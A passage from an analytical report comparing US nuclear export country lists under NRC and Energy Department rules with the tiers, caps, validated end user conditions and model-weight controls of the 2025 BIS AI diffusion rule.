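The two lists have different tests, which explains New Zealand's position. The country gave the assurances that section 109(b) requires, which was enough for the NRC, but the Energy Department generally also looks for a 123 agreement and established nuclear trade.

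It is harder to explain why the NRC's list omits so many countries with 123 agreements. Those agreements already contain similar promises, so the further assurances would seem easy to get. The list's age may explain some of the omissions, since the NRC last amended § 110.26 in July 2014, before the Energy Department's 2015 revision. But Croatia had joined Euratom a year before that amendment, and the NRC still hasn't listed it.

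Using a heat exchanger that carries primary coolant as the minor component, an exporter would need these permissions:

| Item and destination | The part (NRC) | Its drawings (Energy Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat exchanger to Japan | General license | General authorization |
| Pressure vessel to Japan | Specific license | General authorization |
| Heat exchanger to Mexico | Specific license | General authorization |
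| Heat exchanger to New Zealand | General license | Specific authorization |
| Heat exchanger to India | Specific license | Specific authorization |

Permission from one agency does not replace permission from the other. A company with a Mexican customer can send the drawings without applying, but it cannot export the heat exchanger until the NRC licenses it. The exporter should check both lists before promising a delivery date. One NRC application can cover several shipments and destinations, which helps a company that expects repeat orders.

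The problem in New Zealand is the drawings, but few exporters are likely to face it because the country has no nuclear power plants. It would most likely arise when a local workshop finishes or repairs a part for a reactor elsewhere. The mismatch matters more for Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, which all run power reactors and need spare parts.

In all these cases, the Energy Department restricts the export of knowledge less than the NRC restricts the export of hardware. This is strange if the aim is to stop proliferation, because a country can copy a drawing many times but can install a heat exchanger only once. But an advance license is easier to enforce for hardware, because officials can stop a heat exchanger at a port.

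### Amendments in 2025 and 2026

NRC staff had wanted to update Part 110 for new types of reactor since at least 2023. David Skeen, who then directed the NRC's international office, warned in *Rulemaking Plan for the Implementation of Changes to Reflect Advanced Reactor Export* (2023) that regulations written for light- and heavy-water reactors could leave exporters unsure whether to apply to the NRC or the Commerce Department. He proposed extending the entry on zirconium tubes to every kind of fuel cladding and adding the specialized salt that cools some new designs.

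The proposed changes were to the equipment list in Appendix A. They would have clarified which goods the NRC controls without making more of them eligible for the component license, which covers only water-moderated reactors. Under the July 2026 text, a company needs a specific license to export parts for a graphite-moderated reactor, even to Canada.

The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) set expiry dates for some of the agency's regulations. It took effect on January 8, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026). In Part 110, the section on official interpretations will lapse a year after that date unless the NRC extends it, but the general licenses and their country lists have no expiry date.

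In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and led to a broader revision of Part 110. The NRC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a final rule to "streamline" Part 110 and save money for the agency and industry. By March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed the rule as going straight to final form, with publication planned for June 18 and no comment deadline. The NRC had also skipped public comment when it amended Part 110 in 2000, reasoning that the changes involved foreign affairs.

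Publication did not happen in June as planned. In July, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a Nuclear Innovation Alliance tracker based on the NRC's schedule, gave September 1 as the publication date. Its September update gave August 27. The lists and limits in the Code on July 15 predate the August date by six weeks, so an exporter should check the current text before relying on them.

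## The three country tiers of the January 2025 AI diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so the new license requirements never constrained anyone in practice. The text stayed in the regulations, and eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still included one of the rule's main exceptions in August 2026.

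The 2022 and 2023 controls kept even small numbers of chips away from China and other countries of concern. BIS designed the diffusion rule to control large numbers of chips going everywhere else. Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a leading AI model, so BIS reasoned it could influence where such models were trained by controlling where large clusters of chips went. It wanted those clusters where the risk of diversion was low. It also accepted that American companies would need to build some data centers abroad, and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss.

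### A license requirement for every destination

BIS required a license to export an advanced chip to any country, including Canada and the United Kingdom. The requirement also covered re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. A chip counted as advanced if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimeters, so a small chip could qualify if it was powerful for its size. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, far above the 4,800 threshold. Somewhat weaker data center chips remained subject to the 2023 rules, which applied only to the restricted country groups.

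Factories outside the United States make many of these chips. BIS controls such chips through its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods that depend on certain American technology, software or manufacturing equipment. The diffusion rule extended this control to advanced chips going anywhere in the world. A chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Brazil would have needed BIS permission even if it never passed through the United States.

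BIS gave two main reasons for including every country. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and a worldwide requirement would let officials see where chips were going and who was using them. It would also let BIS attach conditions to exports it intended to allow.

Two exceptions applied almost everywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The first, for manufacturing, let private companies receive chips to develop, produce or store them, so a server maker could send boards to an assembly plant in Mexico without a license. The plant couldn't use the chips to train AI models, and the exporter had to be able to account for those that entered and left. The second, an existing exception that BIS widened, covered powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as top-end gaming cards.

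For data center chips, the way around the license requirement depended on the country.

### The three groups

| Common name | Members | Treatment of advanced data center chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 partners, alongside the United States | No license for companies based there, after they sign a certification |
| Tier 2 | Every country not in Tier 1 or Tier 3 | No license for small orders; larger ones by license up to a country cap, or through validated end users |
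| Tier 3 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | License required, with a presumption of denial |

The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The official list has 19 entries because it also includes the United States. An American company needs its home country on the list to pass the rule's headquarters tests.

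Tier 3 included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as countries such as Haiti, Lebanon and Zimbabwe. BIS kept its existing strict policy toward this group. Tier 2 had no list of its own and covered every remaining country, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Brazil, the Gulf monarchies and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

BIS didn't call these groups tiers. Its explanation of the rule and the provisions that created the groups describe what is now called Tier 1 as the destinations in "paragraph (a)" of a supplement to Part 740, and Tier 2 as all other destinations. The word "tier" does appear in the document, but in reference to "Computer Tier 3", a category from older rules on computer exports. Lawyers needed shorter names, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* used the numbered tiers that became standard.

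The rule combined a list of permitted destinations with a list of restricted ones. Countries on neither list fell into Tier 2 by default, and their buyers could get a limited number of chips.

### Why BIS chose the 18

BIS gave two criteria for Tier 1. A country's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests the United States shared with its allies.

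The anti-diversion criterion is a natural basis for a country list, but the ecosystem criterion is much harder to apply. BIS set no measure for it and published no assessments of individual countries, so readers can't tell whether Poland or Switzerland failed on enforcement, ecosystem or both. When BIS explained the controls on AI models, it worded the criterion differently, saying the ecosystem had to encourage uses of AI with "significant economic benefits". That seems to describe many Tier 2 countries.

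### Location and headquarters

A buyer could use the Tier 1 exception only if it, its headquarters, and any ultimate parent company were all located in Tier 1 countries. For example, a French company could buy chips for a data center near Paris without a license, while an Indian company building in the same area needed one.

The French company still had to sign a one-time certification that, unless BIS agreed, it would not pass the chips to companies based outside Tier 1 or rent them out to train the most advanced models for such companies. The seller had to send BIS the certification only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

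| Company and data center | Main route for a large order |
|---|---|
| French company in France | Tier 1 exception, no license |
| Indian company in France | License |
| French company in India | License, or universal validated end user status |
| Indian company in India | License within India's cap, or national validated end user status |
| Chinese company in France | License, with a presumption of denial |

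Chinese-owned companies abroad already faced a license requirement for the most advanced chips before the diffusion rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, the rule moved this requirement from a section on end users into the new worldwide license requirement. The rule also made the location of a company's headquarters matter for companies from friendly countries.

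For some buyers, the two tests conflicted. One paragraph of the rule gave a presumption of approval to applications for any company headquartered in Tier 1, even if the company was located elsewhere. The next paragraph applied the country cap to exports going to any Tier 2 destination. Both paragraphs covered a French company in India. While India had room under its cap, both favored approval. Once the cap was full, the first would still have favored approval, but the second would have favored denial.

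### Small orders in Tier 2

Most buyers in Tier 2 would probably never have dealt with the cap. The low-volume exception let a single recipient get up to 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, each calendar year without a license. BIS considered this well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models.

BIS set several conditions to stop buyers from misusing the exception. It counted shipments by ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate couldn't claim a separate allowance for each subsidiary. The limit covered shipments from all sellers combined. Sellers had to ship directly to the recipient, which excluded sales through distributors, and the exception did not cover resale within the country.

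The seller had to get a statement from the buyer that the buyer had not used up its yearly allowance, and send BIS a copy within 30 days of the export. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, the seller also had to notify BIS beforehand. The buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the yearly limit. BIS relied heavily on buyers' own statements because a seller has no easy way to know what its competitors have shipped.

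BIS planned to add up the chips it licensed for each country and compare the total with that country's cap. Chips sent under the low-volume exception needed no license, so they apparently didn't count. Ten unrelated companies in one country that each used their full allowance from 2025 through 2027 could have received 807 million TPP in total, slightly more than the country's cap.

### The country cap

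For larger orders, a seller had to apply for a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for a country from 2025 through 2027 totaled 790,000,000 TPP, or 50,000 H100s. Above that total, BIS would review applications under a "policy of denial", which is firmer than the presumption of denial it applied to China.

The cap applied to the "installed base" of licensed chips. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke, got lost or left the country stopped counting, which made room for replacements. Because the cap was set in TPP, it would have allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. It would have allowed a country 50,000 H100s but only about 38,000 of AMD's MI325X. BIS set no figure for the years after 2027 and said it would review the limits annually with the State, Energy and Defense Departments.

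A first-come, first-served cap gives companies a reason to reserve more than they need. BIS tried to prevent this by requiring a purchase order, or a similar firm contract, with every application. It would generally license no more than the quantity on the order, and the license would usually last one year instead of the normal four. Sellers had to file separately for each country. BIS also set up a public dashboard showing how much of each country's cap remained.

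The rule set the same cap for every country it covered. The law firm ArentFox Schiff objected in *The Parting Blow* that a single limit, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", would be a nightmare for companies and BIS. A uniform cap poorly reflects what a country needs for ordinary business. It makes more sense as a limit on the size of a cluster in one place, because a training cluster is equally powerful in a large country or a small one. BIS said it wanted buyers in these countries to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier".

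The cap had an odd result even for that purpose, because BIS counted chips by destination. An Indian company that found India's cap full could have applied to put its next data center in Sri Lanka, which had its own cap of 50,000 H100s.

### Doubling the cap by agreement

If a Tier 2 government assured the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with American security interests, BIS could raise the country's cap by up to 100 percent, to a maximum of 1,580,000,000 TPP, or 100,000 H100s. The increase was not automatic, and the rule did not list what a government had to promise.

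The State and Commerce Departments would lead the negotiations. A company that wanted more chips than a country's cap allowed could start the process by saying so in its license application and naming the foreign officials whom US officials should contact. Once a country had an agreement, BIS would add it to paragraph (b) of the supplement that listed Tier 1. In CustomsMobile's July 2025 copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), paragraph (b) has a heading but lists no countries.

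### Validated end users

BIS intended companies with very large plans in Tier 2 countries to become validated end users. It had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the diffusion rule divided it into a universal and a national version. Under either version, a data center owner could receive chips without a license for each shipment after BIS and other agencies had examined it.

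| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
| Company's headquarters | United States or another Tier 1 country | Anywhere except Tier 3 |
| Where it applied | Any country outside Tier 3 | One country; a separate authorization for each |
| Limit on chips | Shares of the company's total computing power | A fixed amount of TPP per company in each country |
| Customer list | Not required | Required, with exceptions such as a legal prohibition |

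Chips sent to validated end users did not count against the country cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* illustrates this with an imaginary company, ABC. Chips that ABC buys under ordinary licenses count against its host country's allocation. Once ABC becomes a national validated end user, the chips it buys count against its own allocation instead.

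The national allocations began at 633,000,000 TPP in the first quarter of 2025 and rose to 5,064,000,000 TPP in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. A single validated company could have held more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary licensees in its country combined. Several companies could have national status in the same country. BIS estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models and set the allocations about 12 months behind that estimate.

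Here are the main limits in H100s, at 15,800 TPP each and rounded:

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per recipient per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 through 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government agreement, at most | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
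| National validated end user, fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The results come out so close to round numbers that BIS probably chose the limits in H100s and converted them afterwards.

BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days and could not add conditions beyond the published ones when it granted them. A company with this status could then open data centers in new countries by giving BIS 180 days' notice before chips went there. It also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and BIS could still require a license for the move.

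National applicants could face extra conditions depending on their location. BIS did not make clear whether they also needed their government's help. Under one provision, BIS might seek assurances from the host government before granting national status. Another provision made an arrangement between the host government and the United States a condition of eligibility. On the stricter reading, a company with excellent security could still be ineligible because its government had no such arrangement.

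### Security conditions

Validated end users had to secure their data centers to a standard well above normal commercial practice. The basic requirement was consistency with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security program for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm it every year. BIS added a long list of specific conditions, including these:

- no windows in the server area, and either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time
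- vetting of everyone with unescorted access, and exclusion of people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country
- no ties to foreign military and intelligence bodies covered by BIS restrictions
- no dependence on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from companies based in Tier 3
- secure shipping, and a report to BIS within 30 days of any theft, loss or tampering
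- an inventory of chips at each facility twice a year, with records open to BIS inspection

The company, even if foreign, also had to follow the US rules on outbound investment, which restrict US investment in certain Chinese technology. It was responsible for keeping its chips from supporting human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance. National applicants had to explain how they could check that chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, because a signal from farther away takes longer to arrive.

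The most demanding conditions, on baseline data center security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel, had the later deadline of January 15, 2026.

With these conditions, BIS relied less on destination to judge risk and more on the building, its owner and its staff, much as the NRC checks each foreign worker before allowing unescorted access to a nuclear plant. The country still mattered, because a Tier 1 company could skip these conditions when it bought chips for use in Tier 1, while a Tier 2 company had to meet them to exceed the cap.

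### Placing a million H100s

A universal validated end user had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries, including the United States. It could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside Tier 1. An American company also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States. The percentages applied to the total TPP of the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned worldwide.

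Suppose an American cloud company owns computing power equal to one million H100s, or 15.8 billion TPP, and wants as much of it as possible in Tier 2. It could arrange its chips like this:

| Location | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 50% |
| Tier 1 partners | 250,000 | 25% |
| India | 70,000 | 7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 70,000 | 7% |
| Brazil | 70,000 | 7% |
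| Poland | 40,000 | 4% |

The company needs at least four Tier 2 countries to reach the 25 percent limit, because three at 7 percent each total only 21 percent. It could instead put 500,000 H100-equivalents in Tier 1 partner countries and none in Tier 2, or keep everything at home. A German company of the same size would face the 25 and 7 percent limits but would not have to keep a fixed share in Germany.

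The company can place 70,000 chips in India, more than the country cap of 50,000, because its universal status exempts them from the cap. Without that status, it would have to compete with every other applicant for room under the cap.

Limits based on shares favor companies that are already large. The cloud company in the example could add a chip in India only if it added about 13 elsewhere. An American company with 10,000 H100s could place only 700 of them in India under universal status, but it could send 1,700 a year there under the low-volume exception without any special status. The limits also tied American companies' growth abroad to construction at home, which fits BIS's stated aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI.

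The company could still serve customers in countries where it had few chips or none. BIS placed no new restrictions on using AI models over the internet, and validated end users could rent out chips for running finished models. Validated end users needed BIS authorization to train the most advanced closed models outside Tier 1, or to rent chips to companies based outside Tier 1 for such training.

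### Model weights

The diffusion rule also created the first BIS control on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that largely determine what it can do. BIS worried that a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere in moments. The rule required a license to export the weights of any closed model, one whose developer has not published its weights, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ computational operations. The control extended to models trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. BIS would presume denial for companies based outside Tier 1. Companies based in Tier 1 could store weights without a license in any country outside Tier 3 if the facility met the main security conditions. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best published one, since a hostile government could download the better model. A developer could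 also adapt a published model without bringing it under the control if the extra training did not exceed the higher of two thresholds. One was 25 percent of a specified amount of training. The other was a fixed number of operations, given as 2 × 10²⁵ in BIS's explanation but 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the regulation itself.

### Rationing by country

The Energy Department and the NRC use the destination country to decide whether an exporter must apply for permission. BIS did this too, but it also capped the total amount it would license for each Tier 2 country. Part 810 has no such caps. The NRC's general licenses have yearly limits, but an exporter who needs to exceed them can apply for a specific license, which the NRC reviews on its merits.

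The difference follows from the risks that concern each agency. One set of enrichment plant drawings could help a country start a weapons program, so the Energy Department reviews the first set as carefully as the tenth. BIS considered chips in Tier 2 countries dangerous mainly in large numbers, since a single H100 is almost useless for training a leading AI model.

Rationing makes one buyer's access depend on what others have bought. Suppose two Brazilian cloud companies with identical owners, customers and security each order 5,000 H100s under ordinary licenses. If the first order fills Brazil's cap, BIS would presume approval for that company and deny the other. The second company would have to wait for a higher cap, reduce its order to 1,700 or seek validated status.

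## Which countries count as trusted, and how a place is gained or lost

All of the 18 Tier 1 partners except New Zealand are also generally authorized destinations under Part 810. The Part 810 list, Appendix A, also includes the IAEA and 33 countries that BIS left out of Tier 1.

| | In Tier 1 | Outside Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| On the Part 810 list | 17: Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, United Kingdom and 10 EU members | 33: the other 17 EU members, Argentina, Brazil, Chile (in part), Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Morocco, Philippines, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Thailand, Turkey, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, Vietnam |
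| Off the Part 810 list | 1: New Zealand | The rest of the world, including China, India, Israel and Russia |

The table uses the nuclear list as of mid-2026. The Philippines, Singapore and Thailand joined the list after BIS issued the diffusion rule.

The nuclear list is probably longer than Tier 1 partly because a place on it gives a country less. General status never covers enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water technology, so the Energy Department can list Kazakhstan and Vietnam beside France without giving them general access to the technologies most directly useful for making a bomb. Tier 1 status excluded no class of chip. Once a French company had signed the certification, it could buy as many H100s for use in France as it could pay for, so BIS had reason to list fewer countries.

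### Six countries that the lists treat differently or leave out

| Country | 123 agreement | Part 810 list | Diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | No | No | Tier 1 |
| Poland | Yes, through Euratom | Yes | Tier 2 |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Tier 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Tier 2 |
| India | Yes | No | Tier 2 |
| Israel | No | No | Tier 2 |

The nuclear list has little to do with how friendly a country is with the United States. New Zealand is not on it, even though the two countries share intelligence through the Five Eyes partnership. An American reactor company therefore generally needs the Secretary of Energy's approval before showing ordinary reactor designs to a New Zealand citizen on a work visa. Under the diffusion rule, by contrast, a New Zealand company could have bought 100,000 H100 chips for a data center in Auckland without a license.

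Poland would have faced tighter limits on chips than on reactor technology. It has chosen Westinghouse reactors for its first nuclear power plant, and the company can send the drawings and report the transfer afterwards. A Polish buyer that wanted more than 1,700 H100s in a year would have needed either a license and room under Poland's cap, or validated status. Switzerland has its own 123 agreement and runs power reactors, but its companies would have faced the same limits on chips.

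BIS's existing country groups make these two exclusions harder to explain. Exporters get the widest choice of license exceptions for countries in Group A:5, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Poland, Switzerland and India were all in that group when BIS wrote the diffusion rule. Taiwan was only in the less favored A:6, yet BIS put it in Tier 1. BIS evidently made a new judgment about chips instead of copying its older one about dual-use goods in general.

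The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory in its 123 agreement, a stronger promise than most American partners have made. This is good evidence about its nuclear intentions, but much weaker evidence about what happens to computer servers in one of the world's busiest trading hubs, so the two agencies could reasonably reach different conclusions.

India and Israel have not joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and the NRC restricts exports to both. That is enough to explain why neither is on the nuclear list, even though India has a 123 agreement. It doesn't explain why they were in Tier 2, because the diffusion rule had no nonproliferation test. Both countries have large technology industries and close security ties with Washington.

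### One nuclear partner, 27 chip destinations

The Energy Department lists all 27 members of the European Union. BIS put 10 of them in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2, a split that Poland and the European Commission protested.

The 10 EU countries in Tier 1 had all joined the EU by 1995. BIS left out the 13 countries that joined in 2004 or later, along with Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. It put Ireland, which is not in NATO, in Tier 1 and Poland, a NATO member, in Tier 2, so NATO membership can't have been the dividing line.

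The US nuclear cooperation (123) agreement with Euratom covers every EU member. Euratom accepted the peaceful-use commitments and US consent conditions for its whole territory, and its own inspectors check civil nuclear material in the member states. The United Kingdom needed its own 123 agreement when it left Euratom.

Under the Euratom agreement, Poland and France meet the most important condition for listing on the same terms, so a Secretary of Energy who wanted to list only one of them would need some other reason. The agreement doesn't guarantee every member a place on the list, because the Secretary still has to make a finding about each destination.

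BIS had no equivalent partner for chips. The EU has a common regulation on dual-use exports, but each member's own authorities issue the licenses and investigate violations. If BIS believed that Germany policed its exporters better than Bulgaria did, it had grounds for treating them differently, but it published no such finding. The distinction it drew between members would also have been hard to enforce. A company could have needed BIS permission to move H100s from France to Poland, but goods travel between EU countries without customs checks.

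### What a government could do to be promoted

The first step for a government that wants a place on the nuclear list is to conclude a 123 agreement. Congress wrote the required terms into section 123a of the Atomic Energy Act, so foreign negotiators can read them before talks begin.

The agreement is not enough by itself, since China, Russia and India each have one but are not on the list. When the Department of Energy upgraded Mexico, it described the agreement as one of "a number of factors", and it hasn't published how it weighs them. Still, a Philippine or Thai official could name the largest obstacle and tell when their country had cleared it.

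The diffusion rule gave officials in Tier 2 countries much less guidance. To meet its anti-diversion criterion, a government could pass an export control law, hire inspectors and prosecute smugglers, though BIS didn't say how much would be enough. The other criterion was the country's AI "ecosystem", which a government could hardly change by decree.

The rule also had no procedure for moving a country into Tier 1. An agreement with Washington raised a country's cap but did not change its tier, so countries had to guess how to join the 18 in Tier 1.

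BIS could defend some of this vagueness. A published checklist encourages governments to pass the right laws without enforcing them, and discretion gives American negotiators something to trade. Energy Department officials also have considerable discretion, but outsiders can compare their decisions with the public 123 agreement and question any departures, whereas Tier 1 had no such reference point.

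### Moves on the nuclear list since 2023

BIS abandoned the tiers before moving any country between them. The Secretary of Energy has changed the status of six countries since the end of 2022, and each decision followed a change in a 123 agreement.

| Country | 123 agreement | Secretary's decision | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Took effect November 2, 2022 | Full general status, December 29, 2022 | 8 weeks |
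| Colombia | Expired September 17, 2013 | Removed, December 29, 2022 | Over 9 years |
| Egypt | Expired December 31, 2021 | Removed, December 29, 2022 | 12 months |
| Philippines | Took effect July 2, 2024 | Added, September 4, 2025 | 14 months |
| Singapore | Took effect December 12, 2024 | Added, September 4, 2025 | Nearly 9 months |
| Thailand | Took effect July 9, 2025 | Added, April 13, 2026 | 9 months |

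Mexico's upgrade was unusually fast, perhaps because the country was already partly on the list. Its old entry covered only the two existing reactors at Laguna Verde and certain research reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Confirms Changes to Generally Authorized Countries Under Part 810*. An American company needed a specific authorization to help plan a new Mexican plant, and generally needed one to employ a Mexican engineer on other controlled work.

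An exporter can't predict when a country will be listed from the date of its agreement. The Philippine agreement took effect five months before Singapore's, but the Secretary added both countries on the same day in 2025. The determination in the Federal Register gives the same short reasoning for both: each has an agreement in force, and the Secretary has considered "the relevant factors". It doesn't discuss either country's record.

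For each of these additions and upgrades, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs Part 810 within the Energy Department, made a recommendation, and the Secretary of Energy then held the usual consultations with other agencies. The new status took effect when the Secretary signed the determination. Companies that already held specific authorizations for the country could switch to the general one, and could often meet both sets of reporting requirements with a single report.

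Companies save substantial work when a country moves to a more trusted tier. Small businesses told the Department of Energy that a first application took up to 40 hours of legal help, though later ones took much less.

Trade policy also seems to affect which countries officials consider. The Department of Energy described Thailand's addition as part of its work under Executive Order 14299, which calls for promoting American nuclear exports, and said it was supporting negotiations on several new 123 agreements. The Secretary must still make the statutory finding for each country, but an administration that wants more nuclear sales has good reason to conclude agreements and then make that finding promptly.

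### No public comment, and a late appendix

The public had no chance to comment on any of the changes in 2023 and 2025. In each case the Secretary of Energy signed a determination, the Federal Register published it some weeks later, and the Department of Energy then issued a final rule to correct Appendix A. In 2025 the Secretary signed the determination and the rule on the same day. The department called the correction "ministerial" in that rule and said comments could not alter it because the determination had already taken effect.

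The department's argument is sound for the correction but doesn't address the more important decision. An exporter or a nonproliferation group might have had useful comments about Singapore before September 4, 2025, but the procedure gave them no opportunity to submit any. Congress has a role earlier, when the president must submit a new 123 agreement for its review, but lawmakers are then considering the terms of nuclear trade as a whole. The Secretary decides separately whether American companies should have to apply before sending reactor manuals.

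BIS consulted the public more on the diffusion rule, but only after the rule took effect. It began accepting comments two days later and had received 67 by the time the docket closed in mid-May, according to a Federal Register record for the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025).

The Energy Department corrects Appendix A last, so the printed list can be wrong for weeks. The Philippines and Singapore had general status from September 4, 2025, but the department didn't add their names to the appendix until November 24. A company that relied on the appendix in October would have filed an application it didn't need.

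The delay is more dangerous when the Secretary removes a country. Colombia and Egypt lost their status on December 29, 2022, but the Department of Energy did not publish the determination until January 31, 2023, and both countries stayed in Appendix A until February 8. For the first 33 days, an exporter could have checked both the appendix and the Federal Register and still not known that a new transfer to Egypt required specific authorization.

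Companies with work already under way had 30 days from publication to apply, which Morgan Lewis calculated as March 2, and could continue until the department decided on their applications. The firm read this grace period as protecting work in progress on January 31. But the determination refers to activities that had general authorization before the date the Secretary issued it, so a company that started work in mid-January had less protection than the firm's summary suggests.

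The text of the removal cites only the National Nuclear Security Administration's recommendation and the Secretary's power to revoke an authorization, while the determinations for new countries record the State Department's concurrence and advice from three other agencies. The Secretary may therefore find it easier to remove a country than to add one. In practice, the department has been slow to use this power.

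### South Africa without an agreement

South Africa is the clearest case of a country staying on the list without a 123 agreement. Its 25-year agreement took effect on December 4, 1997, and expired on December 4, 2022, as South Africa's Department of Mineral Resources and Energy confirmed in *Mineral Resources and Energy on expiry of South Africa and USA Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. Twenty-five days later, the Secretary of Energy removed Colombia and Egypt from the list because they had no agreements, but kept South Africa on it even though its agreement had expired.

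South Africa was still on the list in 2026. Appendix A had 48 entries on September 29, 2025, including South Africa. Adding the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand makes 51, the number the department gave in June 2026. If the department had dropped South Africa in the meantime, the total would be 50.

At first, the most likely explanation for South Africa staying on the list was that the two governments expected to replace the agreement soon. In September 2022 President Biden had sent Congress a four-year extension, described in the White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (2022). The two governments were to execute it once South Africa completed its domestic procedures, but the agreement expired first. The South African ministry said that talks on an entirely new agreement, begun in 2018, were continuing, and Morgan Lewis took the Energy Department's silence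 about South Africa as a sign that they were. The department had waited in a similar case before, keeping Norway on the list in 2015 while the United States and Norway negotiated.

That explanation has weakened over time. The South African Institute of International Affairs' *The Future of South Africa's Nuclear Energy Post-123 Agreement* later described the talks as deadlocked, apparently because South Africa insisted on its right to make its own nuclear fuel. Even the proposed extension, had it taken effect on time, would have expired on December 4, 2026. Egypt lost its place within a year of losing its agreement.

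The NRC acted much faster. Daily Maverick (2023) reported that, in the month the agreement expired, the agency suspended a license for Westinghouse to send fuel assembly components to its subsidiary in Sweden. The Swedish plant would have assembled them into fuel for Koeberg, South Africa's only nuclear power station. NRC official David Skeen explained that the agency had issued the license partly because South Africa had promised to hold the components under the 123 agreement. Once the agreement expired, the NRC could no longer rely on that promise.

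An American company could therefore keep advising Koeberg's operator about ordinary reactor technology without applying to the Energy Department, but Westinghouse could not ship the fuel parts. The law allows this difference because a 123 agreement is only evidence for the Secretary's finding under section 57b(2), whereas the NRC had tied its license to the agreement itself.

Colombia is an older example of the same flexibility, or perhaps of inattention. Its agreement expired in September 2013, yet the department added Colombia to the permitted list in February 2015, in the same revision that removed Thailand for lack of an agreement. The country stayed on the list for almost eight years.

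Since 2022, countries seeking full general status have in practice needed a 123 agreement to get it. Keeping that status has depended much less on the agreement, because a lapse leads to removal only when officials decide to act on it, which has taken anywhere from one year to more than nine. Exporters therefore don't immediately lose a market when two governments miss a deadline, but they also can't assume that a listed country has an agreement in force.

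### The UAE's change of status in July 2026

The UAE has come closer to a promotion than any other country under the AI chip controls. On July 10, 2026, more than a year after it stopped enforcing the tiers, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed the UAE's place in the ordinary country groups.

According to the Federal Register, the change had three parts. BIS removed the UAE from D:3, the group for chemical or biological concerns, and D:4, the group for missile concerns. It added the UAE to A:5, which includes Japan and South Korea (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). It kept the license requirement for advanced chips but exempted recipients it had approved.

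The UAE's exit from the two D groups made more license exceptions available and ended some restrictions on American help with Emirati missiles and drones, but the underlying license requirements for sensitive goods remained. Squire Patton Boggs pointed out that the rule mostly widened access to exceptions, although press coverage had described military goods, satellites and chips as license-free. BIS expected to receive only about 50 fewer license applications a year.

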